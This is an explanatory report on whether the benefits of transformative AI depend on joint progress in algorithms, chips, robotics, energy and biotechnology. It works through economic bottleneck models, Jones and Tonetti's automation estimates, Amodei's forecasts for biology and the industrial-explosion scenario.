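# Do the benefits of transformative AI depend on joint progress in algorithms, chips, robotics, energy and biotechnology?

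## What the benefits are and which technologies they need

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it to arrive tend to expect cures for most diseases, longer healthy lives, cheap housing and goods, and an economy that grows several times faster than today's. They disagree about whether AI could bring all this by itself. AI software runs on chips that need electricity, and people or machines still have to build what it designs or, if the design is a drug, test it in living bodies. Some therefore argue that the benefits depend on joint progress in five technologies (algorithms, chips, robotics, energy and biotechnology), and that the slowest limits how soon the benefits arrive. Others think that capable enough AI comes first and speeds up progress in the other four.

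The steam engine is a common precedent for the first view. In *AI Needs Its Complements*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi write that early engines were expensive and their parts fitted badly. Machines for boring cylinders made the engines stronger and cheaper, better metallurgy produced better rails, and the factory system let Britain use steam power at scale. This history supports the claim that complements matter, but it gives less support to the claim that they must all arrive together, since in Pearl and Badgi's account the improvements followed the engine. The complement they favour most for AI is quantum computing, which is not among the five technologies in this report's question, so the list itself is open to argument.

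### How large a change counts as transformative

The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a more detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed definition, any one of these is enough:

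- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology which then becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly what humans cost;
- a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

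The route through science matters most here because something other than AI ultimately transforms the world. A system could meet the definition by inventing a new source of energy that others then spend decades building. The detailed definition also depends partly on what AI is capable of, while the rough one depends on what happens. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, and much of the dispute about complements concerns the difference between what AI could do and what actually happens.

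Later writers quantified the change. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) observes that the industrial revolution raised growth to about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700, and he defines transformative AI as AI that multiplies the rate of progress by ten. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives the definition that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used, which is AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30% a year, so that it doubles in three or four years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the top of that range as its threshold, calling growth "explosive" if world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year.

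Other people use the term "transformative AI" for smaller changes. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require only that productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers mean a change on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. Open Philanthropy has complained that readers who hear "fourth industrial revolution" imagine something much too small.

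The tenfold version is more useful for a question about complements because it is demanding enough to reveal them. Jones also applies it to any measurable outcome, such as survival with a particular heart disease, so AI could transform medicine without transforming housing. Progress that falls short of this standard could still be valuable. Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about fifty times today's.

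Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is above Nobel Prize level in most fields and works autonomously in millions of copies, but has no body. Jones points out that powerful AI is an input, whereas transformative AI is an outcome. This leaves open whether powerful AI would lead to transformative AI, and Amodei himself lists factors that would limit powerful AI's effects.

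### Three kinds of benefit

A technology can be a strict prerequisite for a benefit, meaning the benefit cannot arrive without it; a pace-setter, without which the benefit arrives more slowly; or an amplifier, which makes the benefit larger or cheaper but does not affect whether or when it arrives. Algorithms, chips and the electricity to run them are prerequisites for every benefit of AI because AI cannot exist without them. The other dependencies vary by benefit.

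Some benefits, such as software, mathematics and advice, are purely digital and need no technology beyond computing itself. Jones expects that a superintelligent system could multiply progress enormously where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design. Robots might amplify these benefits by making data centres cheaper to build, without being necessary for them. The category is narrower than it looks, because a digital product such as a factory-scheduling program produces most of its value in the factory.

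Biotechnology is a prerequisite for medical benefits. In Jones's sketch of how a cancer drug is developed, researchers identify a mutation that drives the tumour, work out the structure and function of the relevant protein, and look for a compound that disrupts it strongly enough with few side effects. Then they test the compound in cells, animals and humans. AI can help a great deal with studying the protein and finding a compound, but testing needs instruments, tissue, patients and time. Robots affect the pace of this work, since human technicians can run a laboratory but not all night at a thousand times the volume. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, read Jones's work as showing that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Approval and adoption are not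 technologies, so having all five technologies ready might still not be enough.

Material benefits are housing, goods and energy itself. People already build houses without robots, so a moderate fall in prices probably depends more on better design and management than on new machines. But it is hard to see how the same number of workers could produce ten times as much physical output unless machines did most of the handling and assembly. So as the hoped-for benefit grows, robotics goes from affecting how fast it arrives to being necessary for it. Progress in energy becomes necessary in the same way, because smelters, kilns and lorries need power beyond what data centres use.

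| Benefit | Algorithms, chips and power for computing | Energy beyond data centres | Robotics | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Prerequisite | Hardly needed | Amplifier | Not needed |
| Medical | Prerequisite | Hardly needed | Pace-setter | Prerequisite |
| Material | Prerequisite | Pace-setter; prerequisite for a tenfold rise | Pace-setter; prerequisite for a tenfold rise | Amplifier (crops, materials) |

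Throughout the table, a benefit may need a technology without needing progress in it. Every digital benefit needs electricity, for example, but if the existing grid has enough to spare, the benefit does not need a better grid. A benefit depends on joint progress only if today's level of some other technology is insufficient for it.

### How the five technologies feed one another

The five technologies also supply each other. Chips and power run the algorithms. Algorithms control robots, help engineers design better chips and help biologists choose experiments. Robots can build power plants, chip factories and more robots, and they can run laboratories. Four of the technologies therefore form a loop in which more power and chips allow more AI, more AI allows more capable robots, and those robots can add power and chips. Biotechnology mostly benefits from this loop without adding to it, since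 it uses computing, algorithms and laboratory robots but does little to speed up chip production.

If every link in the loop responds quickly, progress in algorithms leads to progress in the others, which in turn provides more computing, but one slow link delays the rest. Pearl and Badgi list three links that already constrain AI in the United States: electricity supply, chips made largely in Taiwan, and fibre-optic routes between data centres.

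Joint progress could be necessary without anyone having to coordinate it. Coordination means that a government, a firm or an alliance deliberately times one investment to fit another. Technologies can also advance together by coincidence, each improving for its own reasons until a third party finds a use for both. Prices can link them too. CSIS cites plans by just four American companies to spend over $350 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and spending like that draws in suppliers of chips and power without anyone planning the whole effort.

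### The arithmetic of complements

Economists call inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is a number for how easily one input replaces another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for it (this Jones is Charles, of Stanford), on which they build a growth model of the American economy:

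Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task or input i, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the inputs. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, so output is zero if any input is zero. Output also stays below the amount of the scarcest input, however plentiful the others are.

Suppose that research needs analysis (A) and experiments (E), and that σ is 0.5. Both exponents then equal −1, and the formula shrinks to

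Y = 1 / (1/A + 1/E)

which is half the harmonic mean of A and E. With one unit of each, output is 0.5. Now let AI raise analysis a hundredfold and leave experiments alone. Output becomes 1/(0.01 + 1), or about 0.99, which is 1.98 times what it was. A hundred times as much analysis has not even doubled the research. Another hundredfold increase would add 1%, and infinite analysis would bring output to exactly 1.

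Experiments are far more valuable after the surge in analysis. Doubling them then raises output by 98%, whereas doubling them at the start would have raised it by a third.

The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.9 the same hundredfold increase multiplies output by about 7.5, and at 2 by about 30. It also assumes that the number of experiments stays fixed. If a laboratory spends half its money on each input and analysis becomes free, it can double its experiments with the money it saves, and output then quadruples. Jones models research this way, with the laboratory dividing a fixed budget as well as it can. His symbol for the strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta), equals (σ−1)/σ, so his θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Moving the money helps only where it can soon buy more experiments, which it mostly cannot do when a trial takes ten years.

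Jones adds that the averaging can happen twice, first across the tasks within each field of research, some of which are slow, and then across the fields in the economy, where the slow fields weigh most in the total. He thinks health is similar because people depend on many organ systems, and the failure of any one can kill them. A cure for cancer would be an immense benefit, but heart disease, stroke and dementia would still limit how long people live in good health.

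Amdahl's law in computer science applies the same arithmetic to time. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1/((1−p) + p/s) times faster. If p is one half and s is 100, the result is again 1.98. In a hypothetical drug project with two years of thinking followed by eight years of trials, instant thinking would cut the total from ten years to eight, a speed-up of 1.25. To do better, AI would have to shorten the trials, run some in parallel, or make some unnecessary.

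### How to recognise a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the limit that, if relaxed, would raise output most at a given moment. Development economists look for such limits when they ask what holds back a poor country. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that nobody can tell whether skills are the tightest limit without also looking at finance and infrastructure. Four signs help identify the tightest limit, though each can mislead.

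High prices or rents are the most visible sign of scarcity. Firms bid up whatever is scarce, and its owners earn more than it costs them to supply it. *Duality in Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) describes the mathematical counterpart, the shadow price, as the marginal value of a constrained resource. It is zero when some of the resource is left over. Market prices are a less reliable guide, because a monopolist can charge a high price for something that is not scarce.

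When a regulator or a long contract keeps prices from rising, queues form instead. A queue for grid connections or factory slots shows unmet demand, though it overstates the shortage if applicants join several queues at once.

A large gain from relaxing a limit comes closest to proving that the limit was holding back output, since the definition is based on that gain. In the research example, after the surge in analysis, doubling experiments adds 98% to output, while doubling analysis adds 0.5%. In practice, such evidence usually comes only after someone has paid to relax the limit.

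Constraints last longer when supply has a long lead time, which is the time between deciding to expand it and having the addition in use. A part that is scarce and expensive today may be abundant in a year if factories can add a shift, but a power line that takes ten years to build will limit output for ten years, even if everyone agrees tomorrow to build it.

Expanding one input may do little for growth if a different input is the main constraint, and schooling may be an example. Santos and Hani report that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Ghana's schooling grew strongly, yet its income per head stagnated, while Thailand made less progress in schooling and grew much richer. Perhaps skills were not what Ghana lacked most. But the extra years may also have taught rather little. In six of ten countries surveyed, at least half of the young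 adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. If schooling added few skills, these figures cannot show whether a lack of skills was holding back growth. Counts of installed robots or announced power plants can likewise overstate how much an input has grown.

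## The view that the slowest part sets the pace

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that when productivity grows quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, the slow sectors can limit the growth of the whole economy. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, illustrates this with an imaginary economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings. The research example with σ at 0.5 gave almost the same result.

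Baumol's argument also accounts for how prices have moved. Over recent decades, technology made farms and factories far more productive, which lowered the relative prices of food and televisions and raised average wages. Teaching and health care did not have similar productivity gains, so they became relatively expensive and took a larger share of people's incomes. Further improvements in making televisions matter less to the economy because people spend a smaller share of their income on them.

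Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 applied similar reasoning to a single product. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the later economic models of weak links back to it. The theory is named after the rubber seal that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product works only when ten steps all succeed, and one of them fails half the time, perfecting the other nine cannot raise the success rate above 50%.

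Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which Charles Jones (2025) says has gone on for more than 200 years. If machines took over every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth could explode. But even if machines took over most tasks, any remaining ones that were, in their words, "essential and yet hard to improve" would limit growth. Such tasks can be in research as well as in factories.

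American economic history is consistent with this. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The steady 2% does not prove that weak links held growth back, though. In a talk in May 2026, Jones also raised the possibility that growth would have slowed without these great inventions, and that each one only kept it going.

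### Why several hurdles are worse than one

The Gradient essay uses these ideas to argue against expecting transformative AI soon. It points out that robots' fine motor control lags far behind language models, that experts never write down much of what they know, and that law and custom slow the adoption even of technologies that already work. It argues that these hurdles are "stronger together than they are apart" because AI has to transform every essential sector and every step of innovation before growth can take off.

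If there were five hurdles, each with an independent 80% chance of being overcome by some date, the chance of overcoming all five by then would be only 33%. But the chances may not be independent. An AI system general enough to learn laboratory work, wiring and nursing from a little practice would remove several hurdles at once, and people who expect such a system soon have good reason to reject this calculation.

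Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Its authors cited an industry analysis according to which another tenfold increase in computing would take hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware and was "not practical". Two years later, four American companies planned to spend that much on AI data centres in a single year. This counts against the authors' doubts about scaling but barely weakens their argument about bottlenecks. They think growth could hardly accelerate much without progress in handling the physical world, which more data centres do not bring by themselves, because housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all have a large physical component.

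The essay gives examples of bottlenecks but does not measure how much they matter. Jones and Tonetti try to measure this in a paper they last revised in March 2026 and still label preliminary.

### Automation as a switch from people to machines

In their model, the economy consists of a fixed set of tasks that are complements, with σ at 0.3. The authors support this value partly by noting that computers earn a smaller share of national income than they did in 2000. Within each task, however, a machine can replace a person completely, and firms use whichever costs less.

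Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and finishes three units an hour, so each unit costs $10. A machine costs $20 an hour and finishes 1.9 units, or about $10.53 per unit, so the worker keeps the job. If engineers get the machine to two units an hour, the costs are equal, and after any further improvement the firm switches to the machine.

Switching a task from a worker to a machine saves almost nothing at first, because the switch happens when the two cost the same. Jones and Tonetti write that one answer to how much of past growth came from automation is zero. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would have improved very little. They estimate that in American private business, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. At that rate, a machine that only matched a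 worker when it took over a task would be twice as productive as a worker 20 years later.

Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. The small improvement they find in people excludes the benefits of longer schooling, which are counted separately in the official data they use.

However, Baumol's problem limits the gains from better machines. As machines do their existing tasks more cheaply, those tasks make up a smaller share of total costs, and further improvement adds less to output. For the economy to keep growing, machines have to take on new tasks.

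### What freezing automation in 1950 would have cost

To apply the model to history, Jones and Tonetti use total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. It grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They split it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead over people)

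The baseline combines people's improvement with all other sources of productivity growth, such as better products. In round numbers, 1.2 = −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6), so nearly all productivity growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

They then ask what would have happened if machines and people had improved at their historical rates but machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. They also freeze automation in 1987 and find losses of at least 57% in car-making, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers.

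This result suggests that growth has depended mostly on using machines for new tasks, and much less on improving them at existing ones. If that is right, AI that becomes excellent at a fixed set of tasks will raise growth less than hoped, and progress in robotics matters because it adds physical tasks to that set.

The main weakness is that the data on automation are ChatGPT's estimates. The authors considered hiring research assistants to search the literature instead. ChatGPT listed around a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at roughly ten-year intervals. These estimates average to an automated share of about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

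The estimates depend heavily on that rate. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum estimate of machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the growth lost by freezing automation. The estimates depend less on σ. With σ at 0.1 the loss is at least 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen.

The 87% also depends on two assumptions. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is most expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for machines. They also assume that engineers would have improved machines just as fast even if nobody could put the machines to new uses, though they admit this may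 not be true.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more across the sectors they studied, but in March they put it at 3 or more. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. That figure may not measure quite the same thing as the 87%, which covers only productivity growth. It seems safer to conclude that the spread of automation accounted for a large part of growth than to rely on either number.

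### What infinite productivity at some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much richer the economy would become if machines suddenly did some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/0.98, or about 2%. With σ at 0.3, the gain is under 1%. On this calculation, unlimited free software of perfect quality would add less to GDP than a normal year of growth.

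Cognitive work makes up a much larger share of GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for tasks that people could do remotely at a computer, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work would multiply output by 1.5 to the power 0.43, which is about 1.19 (they print 1.18), a gain of less than a fifth.

| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
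|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks, equally weighted | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The last row shows how much weak links can limit output when σ is low. Even if machines did 19 out of every 20 tasks infinitely well, output would rise to only 3.6 times its current level at a σ of 0.3, because people would still do the twentieth task at their own pace. At a σ of 0.75, output would rise to 8,000 times its current level. Jones and Tonetti suggest that the tasks left to people might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

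These gains are small because the formula assumes that nothing else changes, which leaves displaced workers idle. If all displaced cognitive workers instead moved to the remaining tasks and did them as cheaply as the people and machines already there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 79% instead of 19%. The 79% is an upper limit, because not all accountants will become competent electricians, but 19% is too low for an economy that has had time to adjust.

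### Two simulated futures

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which workers do move and automation speeds itself up. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and helps fund more research. They assume that people improve by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

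If automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, income per person grows by 2.5% a year in 2075, compared with 2% today, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

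No real economy can have infinite income, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth first. The model includes only people, machines and ideas, which leaves out many things that could do so. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* discusses Charles Jones's work and observes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario may therefore be too optimistic about the five technologies, because energy never runs short in it.

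Both scenarios change in the very long run if people must always do some essential tasks. When Jones and Tonetti permanently reserve 3% of tasks for people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5%, the rate at which people improve. In the historical scenario, though, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, because growth accelerates as machines take over other tasks. The Gradient essayists quote the economist Matt Clancy as saying that without complete automation there is "no acceleration at all", but in Jones and Tonetti's model incomplete automation still speeds up growth for several generations.

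Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ (phi). It measures how strongly an increase in output leads, through research and automation, to a further increase. Above 1, the process feeds on itself and growth explodes. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / yearly growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, which is just under 1, and the fuller calculation gives 0.95. For the computer industry, it is about 2. A Φ of 0.95 does not produce an explosion, but growth eventually reaches 19% a year. Growth therefore becomes transformative even in the scenario where historical trends continue, though only after a very long time.

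By this formula, the threshold of 1 lies at an automation rate of 1.75% a year, just above the 1.7% derived from ChatGPT's answers. Halving the automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3%, less than today's. The uncertainty in those answers therefore affects the forecast as much as it affects the history.

Jones has since updated the simulations. In the slides for his May talk, the historical scenario has barely changed, but growth reaches 13% in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the long exponential improvement in computer chips. He may also have lowered σ to 0.2. Conversable Economist reports his calculation that replacing half of all inputs with AI would raise GDP by 19%, which matches the result of the formula above when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0.3, the formula gives 35%.

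### Whether AI will repeat the history of automation

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI". He accepts it as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth. He was writing about a slightly earlier draft, but the March version has the same basic structure.

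In that structure, a single stock of ideas improves all machines at the same rate. Coey replies that firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever task was holding them back. Jones and Tonetti could answer that firms have always had those reasons, since weak links earn high returns, and that machines still took over fewer than 2% of the remaining tasks a year. The single stock of ideas also limits what the model can show about joint progress. Because the model assumes that chips, robots and laboratory instruments improve in step, none of them can fall behind the others, and only human labour lags.

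Coey also notes that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI. The infinite-productivity calculation is a partial answer to this. If perfect software and perfect cognitive work add so little by themselves, self-improving AI has to take over new kinds of tasks before it can transform the economy. Coey suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow quickly, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. The same answer applies if these workers can only do office work, but not if they can also control robots.

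Coey's argument about how research works is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume, following earlier estimates, that new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. Their model represents this effect with a parameter φ (a different quantity from Φ), which they set at −2. Coey thinks AI could ease the difficulty by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work. If AI raised φ to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Nobody has measured such a change, and Coey concedes that the evidence so far is anecdotal. Still, a forecast this sensitive to one parameter should not give much confidence that growth will stay slow.

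Other economists have found that bottlenecks and explosive growth can coexist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and innovation, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. The same is true of Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario. The dispute is therefore more about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks than about whether weak links exist.

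The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this by around 2030, and reads Jones's slow scenario as putting it in the 2040s or later. He argues that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, largely miss the effects of AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. As evidence, he cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the systems have completed increasingly long tasks. He claims that this pattern will extend to physical work.

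That extension is the weakest step, because METR's tasks are mostly done at a computer and provide little evidence of how soon a robot could rewire a house. Jones's own example of a slow transition is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 US government contest for driverless vehicles. But Jones and Tonetti have no evidence that the old rate of automation will continue either. They offer their two scenarios as extremes and expect the truth to be a mixture.

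The Bayesian Investor author accepts that weak links will persist after 2030, but expects them to be limits such as energy supply rather than human labour. He thinks σ will then stop mattering. This seems right about the σ in Jones and Tonetti's forecast, where labour is the scarce input, but not about weak links in general. If robots were plentiful but electricity was scarce, output would still depend on how easily the economy could substitute other inputs for electricity. He disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about when growth will accelerate, but he also expects AI's effect on growth to be delayed until another technology catches up.

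## The view that powerful AI comes first and speeds up the rest

People who expect AI to come first mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last, because AI that can do research and manage projects can also work on better chips, robots, power stations and laboratory methods. If they are right, the other four technologies don't have to advance alongside AI from the start, since AI will speed them up once it is capable enough. Amodei holds a moderate version of this view. In a much stronger version, known as the industrial explosion, robots build more robots and physical production doubles every year or faster.

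### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks people should ask the same about intelligence: how much does more of it help with a given task, and what runs short once there is plenty? His list has five entries:

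- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a scientist is clever, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Small errors grow exponentially in them, and an enormous increase in computing extends the forecast only slightly.
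- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set a maximum speed for travel and a minimum energy for computation.

Amodei argues that only physical laws are absolute limits. He expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but thinks that it "increasingly routes around" them. For example, AI might develop cell cultures that replace experiments on live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials.

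Better technology enters this list indirectly, as when a new microscope supplies missing data or a laboratory robot shortens the wait between experiments. Amodei therefore treats progress in biotechnology largely as a product of AI, whereas in the weak-link view AI has to wait for it.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He claims that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He argues that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

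He gives several reasons for the factor of ten. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. And since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of copies of an AI system could pursue many of them at once.

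This evidence shows that some discoveries came late, but not always that a shortage of intelligence delayed them. Amodei himself blames some delays on a scientific community that would not support promising work, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. Cleverer researchers would not necessarily have persuaded grant funders. For CRISPR, tools such as cheap sequencing may have mattered as much as insight.

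Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. At the ten-year end of that range, both would be a hundredfold acceleration, so the difference must lie in the time spent waiting for results. Suppose that a treatment needs five experiments in sequence and each takes six months. The treatment would take at least two and a half years however many AI researchers worked on it, but with enough laboratories they could finish a thousand such treatments in that time.

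Amodei's scenario does not require better robots before the acceleration starts. AI does the whole job of a biologist, from inventing methods to directing experiments, and it can use existing laboratory robots or instruct human staff. The scenario does require enough chips and electricity to run millions of copies of the AI, as well as laboratories that can carry out perhaps ten times as many experiments. Amodei says little about who would build and staff these laboratories. Drugs would also have to go through trials in patients, though he thinks one that works very well could complete them in about a year.

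### Whether Amodei sets the ceiling too low

Some readers object that Amodei's essay underestimates what AI could do. He describes systems somewhat better than the best humans and imagines what they would achieve over the following decade. But such systems could design more capable successors, and more chips and power could run far more copies. These critics wish he had forecast energy and industrial production first, because a world with vastly more of both could do things the essay doesn't cover.

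Amodei partly answers this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit the results. His critics question his confidence that nobody will find a way around those factors, since AI could devote more thought to each of them than all of civilisation has so far. Nanotechnology or humanlike robots, for example, might speed up experiments.

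The critics are persuasive about what will eventually be possible, but less persuasive about how soon. Researchers can't rely on a quick laboratory substitute for a ten-year human study until they have checked it against what happens in humans, which takes time even if the substitute is excellent. Amodei's ceiling may also reflect what he thinks is desirable, since he writes in another footnote that his pace is probably close to what society could absorb without extreme turbulence. The critics' faster route depends on robots and energy, which Amodei mentions as promising applications of AI but does not examine.

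### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe this route in three stages in *The industrial explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers' physical labour, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories produce the robots and machines for further factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and all cognitive work automated, this equipment could reproduce itself about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology would allow tiny machines to build almost any structure that physics permits. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for production that doubles every week.

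The tenfold gain in the first stage is hard to reconcile with weak-link calculations. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, infinitely good cognitive work would raise output by at most 79% at a σ of 0.3, and a tenfold rise would need a σ of about 0.82. But that calculation assumes the methods and machines used in the remaining work don't change, so most of the tenfold gain would have to come from AI redesigning factories and equipping them better. This is possible, but people would have to build a lot of new machinery before the robots arrive.

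Another estimate supports yearly doubling in the robot-factory stage. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a physicist describes using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If labour is free, these tables can show how much steel, machinery and power it takes to make more of them. He finds that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation.

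A rough calculation suggests that doubling in one year would be difficult but not absurd. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, value American capital at about $70 trillion, and American output in 2023 was about $28 trillion. If Americans consumed nothing and turned all their output into more capital of the same kind, the stock would double in about 1.7 years, ignoring wear. Robots could run factories day and night, and a factory produces more per dollar of capital than a house does, so one year is conceivable if the owners reinvest most of what the robots make.

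Individual industries have grown very quickly before. *How fast could robot production scale up*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examines surges in demand such as American mobilisation in the Second World War and Ukraine's need for drones. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Epoch AI calculates that a similar surge could double the output of established kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months, with people running the factories. But a single industry can grow this fast by taking materials and workers from other industries, which an entire economy cannot do.

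### What a yearly doubling requires

Capacity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but only if everything it depends on keeps up. Suppose that robot factories start by using 1% of the world's annual copper production, that their copper use doubles with their capacity, and that copper production grows by 5% a year. After a little over seven years, the factories would need all the copper produced. Their capacity would have grown about 140-fold by then, and could afterwards grow only as fast as copper production. After ten years it would be about 163 times its starting level, less than a sixth of what uninterrupted doubling would give.

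Forethought argues that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. That may be right, since designers could build robots with less copper or with other metals, and robots could dig more mines. But in the example, slow mining would hold back growth even if there were plenty of copper in the ground. Slow construction of power stations and chip plants would do the same, since their number also has to double unless the factories can be run with less power and fewer chips.

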